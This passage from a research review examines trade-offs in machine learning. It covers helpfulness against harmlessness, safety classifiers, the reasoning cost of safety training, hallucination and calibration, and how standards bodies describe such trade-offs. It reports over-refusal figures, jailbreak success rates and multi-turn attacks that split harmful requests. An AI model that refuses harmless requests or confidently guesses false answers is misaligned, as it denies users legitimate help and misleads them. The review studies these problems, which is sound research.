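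The team compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 requests from real ChatGPT conversations. The model trained with safe completion was safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on openly malicious ones. Its mistakes were less severe, and its safe answers were substantially more helpful. The team saw a similar pattern between o3 and GPT-5, although those models differ in many other ways.

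These results come from OpenAI, which built the models, and another AI model did much of the grading. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to allow general information that the old policy had ruled out. The frontier may therefore have moved partly because the company changed what it counts as harm. That change is a legitimate improvement if the new rule is better, but it is not a technical improvement.

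Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *SHARD*, found a similar benefit in openly available models. They had each model rewrite a sensitive request to bring out a plausible legitimate need, and then revise its original answer to meet that need. A judging model found the revised answers more helpful for six of the seven models and less helpful for the seventh, a small Mistral model. In the best case, it preferred the revised answer about 70% of the time and the original about 4%. For every model, it rated more than 90% of the comparisons a tie on harmlessness, so the extra help seldom made answers more dangerous. In a small sample, the judge agreed with the majority of human raters on 76% of helpfulness comparisons and 82% of harmlessness comparisons.

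Partial answers can't remove the conflict completely. If a chemist and a poisoner type the same words, a model that receives only those words can't withhold a detail from the poisoner without also withholding it from the chemist. No training method can remove this part of the trade-off, because the words don't show who is asking. A developer could reduce it by checking users' identities and giving professionals fuller access.

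### Separate safety filters

Developers can also leave the assistant as it is and add classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested this at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers*. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate on ordinary user requests by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. An earlier version had refused far too many harmless requests.

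Cunningham and colleagues (2026) reduced both compute use and refusals of ordinary traffic in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A filter that needs little compute examines all the traffic and passes only suspicious conversations to a more compute-intensive one. The system used one-fortieth of the compute needed to run their full classifier on everything, and it refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. The refusal rate is low partly because the filters cover a narrow range of topics, mainly chemical, biological and similar weapons, which few users ask about. A filter for every kind of harmful request would probably stop more legitimate ones.

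Chittepu and colleagues build the safety requirement into training. They train one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximise helpfulness subject to a cap on average harm, the kind of cap used in the formal definition of a trade-off. They test the result on held-out data, and the procedure returns no model unless they can be confident that it meets the cap. On three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, they report gains in both helpfulness and harmlessness over previous methods. The guarantee covers harm only as the harm-scoring model measures it, on requests like those in the test.

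### Where the conflict remains

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) used Anthropic's 2022 comparisons to train 54 small reward models on helpfulness, harmlessness or both. Of the test items that at least one of the two specialised models got right, the model trained on both also got about 62% right on harmlessness tasks and 57% on helpfulness tasks.

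This is a demanding standard, because the two specialists often give opposite answers, and then one of them is bound to be right. The scores on XSTest, a common test of over-refusal, give a fairer picture of the mixed model:

| Reward model trained on | Correct when it should favour refusing | Correct when it should favour answering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% | 52% |
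| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% | 51% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% | 75% |

The mixed model is worse than each specialist at that specialist's own task but much better overall. Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the cause inside the models and found that about half of the neurons that mattered most for one goal also mattered for the other, compared with 30% by chance. When they copied the activity of these shared neurons from each specialist into the mixed model, the two specialists' activity tended to push its harmlessness judgements in opposite directions but had almost no effect on helpfulness tasks. The two goals seem to compete for the same parts of a small network. A larger network might have room to separate them, as the 2022 results suggest, but this study did not test one.

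Newer defences can also make models refuse more harmless requests. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. They trained models to assess the user's intent, write down a decision to comply or refuse, and only then reply. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the share of safe responses rose from 59.9% to 90.4%. But over-refusal rose from 10.0% to 20.4% on XSTest and from 30.0% to 54.4% on a second test. Six general benchmarks did not reveal this problem, as the average score barely changed (66.3% before, 66.8% after).

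One of the methods they used for comparison raised the same model's safety only modestly, to 67.2%, but it also slightly reduced over-refusal on XSTest, to 8.4%. None of the methods they tried on this model reached 90% safety without at least doubling over-refusal on that test.

### Does safety training make models reason less well?

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 examples of refusals. In one version, the examples contained a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal. In the other, they contained longer reasoning. The study's reasoning score is the average over three tests of mathematics and science.

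| Stage of training | Reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After adding short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After adding reasoned refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The short refusals made the model almost completely safe but erased all its gains from reasoning training. The reasoned refusals lowered its score by only seven points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the harmful questions. Huang and colleagues conclude that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off", though they limit the claim to training that teaches reasoning before safety.

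Their other experiments suggest that the examples themselves cause part of the loss in performance. A third model, LIMO, scored eight points lower on a science test after training on the reasoned refusals, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly. Becoming safer therefore cannot explain its lower score. A model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning lost only one point after training on the same examples, which had also come from a DeepSeek model. Huang and colleagues therefore guessed that safety examples do less damage when they resemble a model's own way of writing, although in this case they also reduced harmful answers less.

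*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) follows up this idea. The researchers rewrote existing safety examples to match the style of the model being trained. Compared with ordinary training on the same short refusals, this improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% and kept the model just as safe. The further the original examples were from the model's style, the more its reasoning declined. Much of the safety tax therefore seems to come from training data that doesn't match the model's style.

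*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) still defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause, and notes that the methods it reviews reduced the loss but did not eliminate it. By contrast, *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training, so the tax is zero if the score stays the same or rises. Under this definition, researchers can measure whether a training method causes a loss, although a loss under one method doesn't rule out a better method.

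### What the hallucination theorems prove

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that some models must produce them even if everything in their training data is true. The result concerns arbitrary facts, such as people's birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. Roughly,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{share of facts seen exactly once} - \text{miscalibration}$$

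with some small terms left out. A model is calibrated in this sense if the statements it considers about equally likely turn up in real text as often as the model produces them.

The argument uses an old statistical result that the share of facts appearing exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of how often the next fact will be new. Suppose 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once. Then about 20% of the birthdays in fresh text will be new to the model. To match real text, a calibrated model has to state unseen birthdays about 20% of the time. The training data doesn't show which unseen birthdays are true, and far more are false than true, so nearly all of these statements will be wrong. The previous section described a similar problem with photographs, where a model could recognise a rare view only by memorising its single example.

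The theorem identifies a fundamental trade-off between imitating the distribution of real text and avoiding false statements about arbitrary facts. It applies most directly to a model that has only learned to predict text. An assistant doesn't have to imitate text. If it says "I don't know" whenever someone asks for an unfamiliar birthday, it breaks the calibration condition, but this is not a fault. Kalai and Vempala expect later training to reduce hallucinations. They also found no statistical reason for models to hallucinate about arithmetic or about facts that appear many times in the data.

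Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make the broader claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no model can correctly answer every question that a computer could in principle answer. They count any difference between a model's output and the correct answer as a hallucination. Their proof lists all possible models and questions in order, then defines the correct answers so that the first model is wrong on the first question, the second on the second, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about something. The proof doesn't show how often a model will be wrong about questions people actually ask, and it counts "I don't know" as an error whenever a correct answer exists.

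In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a simple counterexample to the informal claim that language models inevitably hallucinate. A program with a calculator and a fixed table of questions and answers, which says "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates, but it is not very useful. The practical question is how many good answers a model has to give up to avoid bad ones.

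### When it pays to guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing partly because of the way people score them. Most popular benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule a guess can only help. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs k points. A model that has a probability p of being right can expect to score

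$$p - k(1-p)$$

if it answers and zero if it doesn't, so answering pays only when p is greater than k/(k + 1). If a wrong answer costs three points, the threshold is 75%. A model that is 90% sure should answer, because it expects to gain 0.6 points, while one that is 60% sure should not, because it expects to lose 0.6.

The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models both know the answers to 600 out of 1,000 questions. One answers "I don't know" to the other 400, while the other guesses and gets 80 of them right. On an ordinary benchmark, the model that guesses scores higher, with 68% against 60%. If each wrong answer loses three points, its 320 wrong answers reduce its score to 680 − 960 = −280, while the model that doesn't guess scores 600.

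OpenAI's 2025 article on the paper includes a real comparison of this kind. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its older o4-mini model almost never declined to answer, and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer GPT-5 thinking mini declined 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. It gave up two percentage points of accuracy and made about a third as many errors. With a three-point penalty for each wrong answer, though, both models would have scored worse than one that never answered.

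Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the penalty for a wrong answer in their instructions, so that a model can adjust its caution to the task. A doctor might want a high confidence threshold, while a novelist looking for ideas might want a low one. This works only if the model can estimate how likely its answers are to be right. A model that assigns 80% confidence to answers that are right only half the time will still answer, and will lose an average of one point per question.

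Unless a model can identify exactly which of its answers are wrong, declining more questions to avoid errors will eventually remove some right answers too. Developers can reduce this trade-off by giving the model more information, for example through a search tool, or by improving its ability to judge whether its answers are right.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures guessing with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the "hallucination rate" is the share it answered wrongly instead of admitting that it didn't know. The following figures come from the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

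| Model | Developer | Month | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October | 4% |

Leading models released within months of each other differ by a factor of almost 15 in how often they guess when they lack an answer, so the rate must depend heavily on how developers build and train them. This is strong evidence that models built with today's technology don't have to guess half the time in such cases.

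A model with a lower hallucination rate can still give more false answers, because the number of false answers also depends on how much the model knows. Suppose one model answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrong on half of the rest. Its hallucination rate is 50%, and it gives five false answers. Another model answers only 40 correctly and has a rate of 11%, so it gives six or seven false answers.

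The figures also don't show that a model can become more cautious without losing right answers. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, and a cautious model may decline some questions that it would have got right. In addition, the models ran at different effort settings, which control how much they reason before answering. To measure the effect of caution, a tester would have to run the same model under several penalties for wrong answers and count how many right answers it loses as its errors fall.

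## How often have reported trade-offs gone away?

Nobody appears to have counted how often reported trade-offs have gone away. Of the trade-offs in the previous sections that do not follow from a theorem, most have shrunk as methods improved, and a few have disappeared in the settings researchers tested. Researchers have also mistakenly claimed to have overcome trade-offs because their comparisons were unfair or their tests were too easy.

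### Why there is no count

Reviews of trade-offs list conflicts but do not follow them over time. *Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023) catalogues ten interactions between properties such as accuracy, privacy and transparency, but does not examine how many of the conflicts later went away. *Causality-Aided Trade-off Analysis for Machine Learning Fairness* (2023) counts how many fairness methods produce each trade-off on each dataset, but it compares the methods at one time, so it can't show what later happened to a reported trade-off.

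Counting how often reported trade-offs have gone away would require a list of all of them, and no such list exists. Researchers also disagree about whether the same two properties conflict. Sanderson and colleagues wrote that fairness provisions "never" improve accuracy, and *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) treats exceptions to this trade-off as isolated cases. But Smith and colleagues found that fairness and accuracy nearly always improved together in property tax. For fairness and robustness, *Causality-Aided Trade-off Analysis* concludes from experiments that trade-offs are "inevitable", while *A.I. Robustness* (2022) describes research in which some robustness methods also improved fairness.

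A trade-off can also seem to vanish when a second team measures a different property under the same name. For example, researchers use "robustness" for both coping with mislabelled training data and resisting deliberate attacks. Sanderson and colleagues point out that a model that copes well with mislabelled data is likely to be more accurate, while one trained on a large dataset to resist attacks is likely to be less accurate.

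Finally, a surprising reversal attracts more attention than another confirmation. Suppose researchers have reported 200 trade-offs, and 40 of them later disappeared. If follow-up studies cover 30 of those 40 but only 20 of the 160 that remained, 60% of the follow-ups will report that a trade-off disappeared, although only 20% of all the reported trade-offs did. Reviews can be skewed the other way, as when Cresswell searched only for conflicts.

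### Four possible outcomes

To classify a trade-off, an evaluator has to compare the best model that meets a requirement with the best model that ignores it, using the same metrics and a comparable test each time. There are four possible outcomes:

- **Removed:** the two models score equally well, within measurement error.
- **Reduced:** the difference between them has shrunk, but it is still measurable.
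- **Unchanged:** researchers have tried to shrink the difference and failed.
- **Proved under assumptions:** a theorem sets a minimum loss for every method.

The first three outcomes describe observed frontiers, so a later model can change them. They also depend on how strict the requirement is. In the lender example, model C could meet a 3-point cap on the gap between groups without losing accuracy, but meeting a 2-point cap still reduced accuracy.

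A proved trade-off can still shrink in practice if current methods give up more than the theorem requires, or if a slightly weaker requirement is acceptable. *Trustworthy AI* (2021) describes a proof by Cummings and colleagues that differential privacy conflicts with exactly equal recall across groups. They also showed that a differentially private classifier can have approximately equal recall.

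| Trade-off | Outcome | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates and accuracy | Proved | Zhao and Gordon's minimum total error when base rates differ |
| Equal predictive value and equal error rates | Proved | Chouldechova's identity, for imperfect models that raise false alarms |
| Equal recall and precision on short lists | Removed | No significant loss of precision in Rodolfa and colleagues' four problems |
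| Interpretability and accuracy on tables | Reduced | Small models recovered part of the loss by imitating opaque ones |
| Interpretability and accuracy on images and language | Unchanged | No readable model performs as well as a large network |
| Robustness and accuracy on images | Reduced | The average gap on ImageNet fell from 25 points to less than 14 |
| Privacy and accuracy | Proved, but also reduced | Bassily and colleagues' minimum loss; De and colleagues' gain of almost ten points |
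| Helpfulness and harmlessness | Reduced | OpenAI's safe completion made safe answers more helpful |
| Alignment training and general ability | Removed in large models | Anthropic's two largest models in 2022 did as well or better after training |
| Safety training and reasoning | Reduced | Smaller losses when examples matched the model's own style |
| Imitating text and avoiding false statements | Proved | Kalai and Vempala's theorem on calibrated models |
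| Answering questions and avoiding errors | Reduced | GPT-5 thinking mini made a third as many errors as o4-mini, with two points fewer right answers |

The table leaves out property tax because nobody had measured a trade-off there in the first place.

### Bias and variance

One of the oldest trade-offs in machine learning is between two sources of error. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a different sample of data. Bias is the difference between the models' average prediction and the truth, and variance measures how much the predictions differ from one another. For squared error,

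$$\text{expected error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

where noise is the part of the outcome that no model can predict. Suppose the true value is 10. A simple model predicts 7 or 9, equally often, depending on its training sample. Its average is 8, so its squared bias is 4, its variance is 1 and the two add up to 5. A more flexible model predicts 6 or 14. Its bias is zero, but its variance is 16.

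Textbooks taught that a developer must balance bias and variance. A model with too few parameters misses real patterns, while one with too many fits the noise in its training sample, so error on new data should fall and then rise as a model grows. Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, traces the idea back to at least 1952. Geman and colleagues gave its best-known statement in 1992, writing that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance".

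The equation does not imply a trade-off between bias and variance, because both terms can fall when the total error falls. In their experiments, Geman and colleagues found the expected trade-off for two simpler methods, but the variance of their neural networks fell as the networks became large. They attributed this to problems with training and kept the general claim. Neal later found that both bias and variance fell as modern networks became wider.

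Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, connected the old curve with the new results. They trained models on 10,000 images of handwritten digits and gradually increased the number of parameters. Test error first fell and then rose, as in the textbook curve. It peaked at about 10,000 parameters, when the model had just enough to fit every training image exactly. With more parameters, it fell again, to below its earlier minimum. They called this pattern double descent.

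Belkin and colleagues attribute the second fall to which exact fit the training method finds. A model with barely enough parameters has to take an irregular shape to fit every training point. With more parameters, many exact fits exist, and the training method produced the one with the smallest coefficients, which tends to be smoother. They suggest that statisticians missed the pattern partly because they usually studied small, fixed sets of inputs or used techniques that prevent an exact fit.

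Later researchers disagreed about how much double descent had overturned. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) re-examined the evidence from methods other than neural networks. In the decision tree experiment, for example, Belkin and colleagues had made a single tree larger, then kept the tree size fixed and averaged more and more trees. Each change alone gave an ordinary curve, and the second descent began exactly where they switched from enlarging the tree to adding trees. When Curth and colleagues measured complexity by the number of parameters a model effectively uses on new inputs, the double descent curves became traditional U-shaped curves.

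Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reproduces double descent in a simple linear model and argues that decades-old theory can explain it. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, consider its cause still poorly understood in general. In their experiments on small images with some wrong labels, individual networks had the usual peak in error, but there was no pronounced peak when they averaged the predictions of networks trained with a different, noisier method. The peak is therefore not an inevitable result of model size.

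Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber (2020), in *On lower bounds for the bias-variance trade-off*, proved that no method can avoid a bias-variance trade-off in several standard statistical problems, such as estimating an unknown curve from noisy observations. If a method's bias shrinks faster than the best achievable overall error, its variance becomes very large. The strength of the trade-off depends on the problem. For example, when most of the unknown quantities are zero, the best methods do not need to balance bias and variance.

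This proof is compatible with Neal's experiments. It sets a lower limit on variance at a given bias, but a narrow network can be far above that limit, so widening it can reduce both bias and variance. The general trade-off is therefore proved under assumptions, but wider networks do not necessarily have higher variance. A larger model can still be worse, as happens near the peak.

### Accuracy and calibration

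A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, 80% of its predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. To measure miscalibration, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and calculate

$$ECE = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\right|$$

where n is the total number of predictions and n_m is the number in bin m. ECE stands for expected calibration error. Suppose a model makes 60 predictions with 90% confidence and gets 75% of them right, and makes 40 with 60% confidence and gets 60% right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 15 points, or 9 points.

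*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reported that networks had become more accurate but less well calibrated. When classifying small photographs into 100 categories, a five-layer network of a 1998 design had an average confidence that closely matched its accuracy, while a 110-layer network of a 2016 design was more accurate but substantially overconfident. Guo and colleagues noticed that once a network classifies almost all its training images correctly, it can still improve its training score by becoming more confident. During one stage of training, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the network's probabilities got worse.

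The same paper also described a remedy called temperature scaling. A network gives each class a raw score z, which it converts into a probability. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number T first:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The developer chooses T using data that the network did not train on. A network that gives two classes scores of 4 and 0 is 98% confident in the first class. Setting T to 2 lowers that confidence to 88%, but the first class still has the higher score, so the model's answers and accuracy stay the same. Guo and colleagues found this method surprisingly effective on most of their datasets, so by 2017 developers could correct much of the miscalibration without losing accuracy.

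Newer designs also reduced miscalibration before any correction. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image classifiers, grouped into 16 families by design. Several recent families were both more accurate and better calibrated than older networks. Within most families, though, larger models were more accurate but slightly less well calibrated, even after temperature scaling.

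Each family therefore had its own frontier between accuracy and calibration. A developer who tried only different sizes of a design called BiT would have found a trade-off, but switching to another design, the vision transformer, gave better calibration at the same accuracy. Increasing BiT's initial training set from 1.3 million to 300 million images improved accuracy but had no consistent effect on calibration. For image classifiers, then, the trade-off is reduced, and the general claim that more accurate networks are less well calibrated no longer holds.

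For language models, the evidence is mixed. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that training models to follow instructions makes their confidence less reliable. The six models tested were also more confident in an answer they had written than in the same answer when it came from a user. Presenting a model's answer as if the user had written it improved calibration by up to 26% without retraining, so part of the problem was the format of the conversation.

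*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Larger models and more reasoning generally helped, but newer models were not always better. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tests, but underconfident on easy ones. Lowering confidence everywhere would therefore make calibration worse on easy tests.

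A model's estimates can also rank problems by difficulty without matching its true chance of success. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) asked a model to estimate its chance of settling open conjectures in geometry and then to attempt 87 of them. The estimates had an AUC of 0.714, which means that if we pick one conjecture the model settled and one it did not, the settled one had the higher estimate about 71% of the time. AUC depends only on the order of the estimates, so it would be the same if every estimate were 20 percentage points too high.

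The trade-off is hard to track over time because developers often don't report calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that they easily could, since existing metrics need only a confidence score for each answer and a judgement of whether the answer was correct.

### Trade-offs wrongly announced as solved

Postprocessing, a 2016 method from Hardt and colleagues, equalises error rates across groups by giving each group its own cut-off score after training. Hundreds of later papers claimed to improve on it. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) tested such claims by training 11,000 models on six datasets, and identified two common errors in earlier comparisons.

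The first error was to compare methods that were allowed different gaps in error rates between groups. Researchers usually made postprocessing equalise error rates exactly, while their own method left a small gap. Suppose postprocessing gives 78% accuracy with no gap, and a new method gives 80% with a 5-point gap. Postprocessing might also reach 80% if it were allowed a 5-point gap, so the two-point difference in accuracy doesn't show that the new method is better.

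The second error was to compare methods built on different underlying models. A new fairness method may perform well only because it uses a better predictor. To correct for this, Cruz and Hardt chose new cut-offs for each group in each finished model to maximise accuracy, ignoring fairness. They call this step unprocessing, and it shows how accurate the model's underlying scores are. They then applied postprocessing to the model with the most accurate scores at every permitted gap.

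That model, with different cut-offs, matched or beat all the others at every level of fairness. The fairness methods therefore offered no better trade-off than a good predictor with simple cut-offs. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' estimate that the best existing methods were already close to the true frontier on standard datasets.

Some fairness methods had higher test accuracy than ordinary models of the same type. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computing power may be one reason, since one of these methods took about ten times as long to train. The result therefore may not show that fairness itself improves accuracy.

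Cruz and Hardt's results cover data in tables, one kind of fairness and methods with usable public code. Where the law forbids separate cut-offs for each group, another method may still be the best choice. They also cite similar findings about weak comparisons in other fields, including search engines and recommendation systems.

Claims about robustness have failed for a related reason. Many of the defences that stronger attacks later defeated had seemed to work only because the first tests were too weak. A weak attack overstates robust accuracy, which makes the trade-off look smaller than it is.

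### What rate can a reader infer?

Researchers removed two (25%) of the eight trade-offs in the table that have no theorem behind them. That figure depends on how the rows are divided. Combining the two rows on alignment and safety training into one "reduced" row gives one in seven (14%), while counting Rodolfa and colleagues' four problems separately gives five in eleven (45%). The table also covers well-known trade-offs that many researchers have worked on, so it is a poor guide to a trade-off that a single team has reported on a single dataset.

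Reported trade-offs that were not backed by a theorem have usually shrunk but not disappeared. When only experiments support a newly reported trade-off, it is reasonable to expect better methods to reduce it, but there is no reliable estimate of the chance that they will remove it.

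## How do standards, guidance and the EU AI Act describe trade-offs?

Most official texts describe trade-offs as possible or common, not as permanent. They seldom cite evidence, and they use the same cautious language for mathematically proven trade-offs as for those that better methods have reduced. The EU AI Act makes some duties depend on what is technically feasible, so a company that can show a trade-off is unavoidable may have to do less to comply, although the Act itself doesn't call any trade-off unavoidable.

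### NIST's risk framework

The US standards agency NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. One chapter, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and warns that in addressing them "tradeoffs are usually involved". The wording becomes weaker when NIST turns to particular pairs:

- **Interpretability and privacy:** trade-offs "may emerge" in certain scenarios.
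- **Accuracy and interpretability:** organisations "might face" a trade-off.
- **Privacy and accuracy:** privacy techniques can reduce accuracy "under certain conditions such as data sparsity".

NIST cites no research for any of these. "Might" fairly describes the evidence on interpretability, where the loss of accuracy depends heavily on the type of data. On privacy, NIST's condition explains only when the loss is large, because the minimum loss that Bassily and colleagues proved for differential privacy shrinks as a dataset grows but never reaches zero. NIST's wording doesn't indicate that a theorem supports the privacy trade-off and that only experiments support the interpretability trade-off.

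NIST also writes that accuracy and robustness "can be in tension". It defines robustness here as performing well in many circumstances, including unexpected ones, and discusses adversarial examples under security. The accuracy gap between adversarially trained and ordinary image classifiers is therefore not direct evidence for NIST's statement.

The NIST framework's advice on trade-offs is better than its evidence. NIST explains that measurements can show whether a trade-off exists and how large it is, but that choosing a balance depends on values and needs a transparent justification. An organisation that follows this advice would measure a trade-off before accepting it, but NIST doesn't suggest checking whether a different method would reduce it. The framework is voluntary (NIST, 2023), and NIST is now revising it.

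### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

NIST (2025) is more assertive in its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, which covers attacks on AI systems and defences against them. It states without qualification that there are trade-offs between explainability and adversarial robustness, and between privacy and fairness. Systems built only for accuracy "tend to underperform" on robustness and fairness, and those built for robustness "may exhibit lower accuracy".

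Unlike the framework, the taxonomy gives references for these statements. One of its three references for the drawbacks of robustness is a 2021 workshop paper by Benz and colleagues, *The triangular trade-off between accuracy, robustness, and fairness*. Such references can show only that a trade-off occurred with the methods available at the time.

NIST concludes that it "may not be possible" to maximise all these properties together, and that fully describing the trade-offs is an open research problem. In slides for a 2025 presentation, Apostol Vassilev, the taxonomy's lead author, called it "impossible" to maximise them all, with accuracy and adversarial robustness as the first example. Nobody has proved this for real images, so the report's wording is more accurate.

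The taxonomy illustrates the trade-off with a Pareto frontier on a hypothetical plot of accuracy against robustness. NIST adds that if one model is best on both, Pareto optimisation will find it, so the plot doesn't imply that a trade-off must exist. But NIST doesn't distinguish the true frontier from the observed one, so a developer whose model is the best anyone has built could wrongly conclude from the plot that no better one is possible.

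NIST also recommends testing new defences on several properties at once and comparing them on such a plot. It warns that published results on defences often can't be compared, because researchers make different assumptions and use different methods. It usually gives the conditions for the theorems it reports. For example, it describes a proof that a model can't always detect unfamiliar inputs, and specifies that this holds when unfamiliar and familiar inputs overlap.

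### Two ISO/IEC reports

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have published two technical reports that mention trade-offs. A technical report gives information and sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the first, TR 24028 (2020), without changes as *Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

TR 24028 advises readers to consider "the trade-off between the accuracy and understandability of an explanation". This concerns the accuracy of the explanation, not of the model, so it doesn't support the claim that interpretable models are less accurate. Suppose a lender gives an applicant two reasons for refusing a loan. Two reasons are easier to understand than a list of 40 factors, but they leave out more of what affected the model's output. The model's predictions are equally accurate whichever explanation the lender gives.

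The references confirm this reading. The report cites eight papers from 2015 to 2018 on producing or evaluating explanations, including the one that introduced SHAP. In an earlier passage on interpretable models, it cites the paper on CORELS, the algorithm that found the short list of rules for predicting arrest. It also treats explainability as a requirement for some uses, however accurate the system is. Systems that can't give a meaningful account of how they work "are not suitable" for products that need a high level of explainability.

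TR 24028 warns that removing bias is "not always possible" and that "complex trade-offs" can have unintended results. It mentions cases in which reducing bias against one group increased it against another, but cites none of them.

The second report, ISO/IEC TR 24027, *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), has the stronger wording. It says that fairness "often means making trade-offs" and that some priorities "cannot be reconciled by an alternative system design". Its example is a university that uses AI to award scholarships. The admissions office wants awards spread across regions, and a professor wants one for a particular student. No algorithm can give the same scholarship to two students, but the university could fund another, so even this conflict depends on circumstances. The example involves no loss of accuracy, and the report cites no research for the passage.

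TR 24027 also claims that classification algorithms "cannot function without bias", because treating all subgroups equally would mean giving everyone the same label. This could mislead if quoted alone, because it depends on the report's unusually broad definitions. The report defines bias as any systematic difference in treatment, and a group as any set of things with a shared characteristic. People who will repay a loan are therefore a group, and a useful credit model has to treat them differently from people who won't.

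The claim would be false if applied to men and women, because Zhao and Gordon's network selected both at nearly equal rates and still predicted income well.

### The EU expert group and the UK regulator

In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The group wrote that tensions between its requirements "may lead to inevitable trade-offs", which leaves open whether trade-offs will arise but treats them as unavoidable when they do. It also wrote, without citing a study, that making a system more explainable may reduce its accuracy.

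The group's procedure for handling trade-offs was more careful than its description of them. Developers should:

1. Identify the interests and values in conflict.
2. Assess the risk to ethical principles and fundamental rights, taking the state of the art into account.
3. Record the decision and the reasons for it.
4. Keep reviewing whether the decision is still appropriate.

If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, they should not proceed with the system in that form. The fourth step gives a developer a reason to revisit an old decision when a better method appears, although the group didn't explicitly mention new methods.

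In the same year, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, took a different view, writing that the choice between explainability and accuracy may often be a false dichotomy. This matches the evidence for tabular data but not for images and language, though the ICO's "may often" allows for those exceptions.

The ICO's 2020 guidance on AI and data protection discusses several trade-offs, including privacy against accuracy. It advises organisations to consider technical ways to reduce the need for a trade-off, and to review their decisions as new techniques emerge. This advice is the clearest statement in these texts that a trade-off may depend on current methods.

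### Financial supervisors on explainability

Banking regulators have long expected banks to understand their models. In 2001 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, warned that a "black box" that a bank's staff poorly understand gives no confidence in the resulting credit ratings. Some regulators are stricter, such as the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, which tells banks that an outside supplier's model is not fit for purpose if they don't fully understand it.

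Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, propose more flexibility. They wrote the paper for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, but the views are their own. They reviewed six sets of guidance from five countries and found that only a couple mention explainability, while many require it implicitly. For instance, a bank must document a model's logic and have independent staff check that it is sound. Complex AI models may fail such requirements.

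The paper's case for flexibility rests on the claim that better performance "often" comes at the expense of explainability. The footnote to that claim cites only *Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2023), a report by the European Banking Authority (EBA). Banks use IRB models, which are internal models, to calculate how much capital to hold against bad loans. In its announcement of the report, EBA (2023) says it presents feedback from a consultation and gives an overview of current uses. A consultation can record what banks believe about their models, but it doesn't test whether simpler ones would have performed as well.

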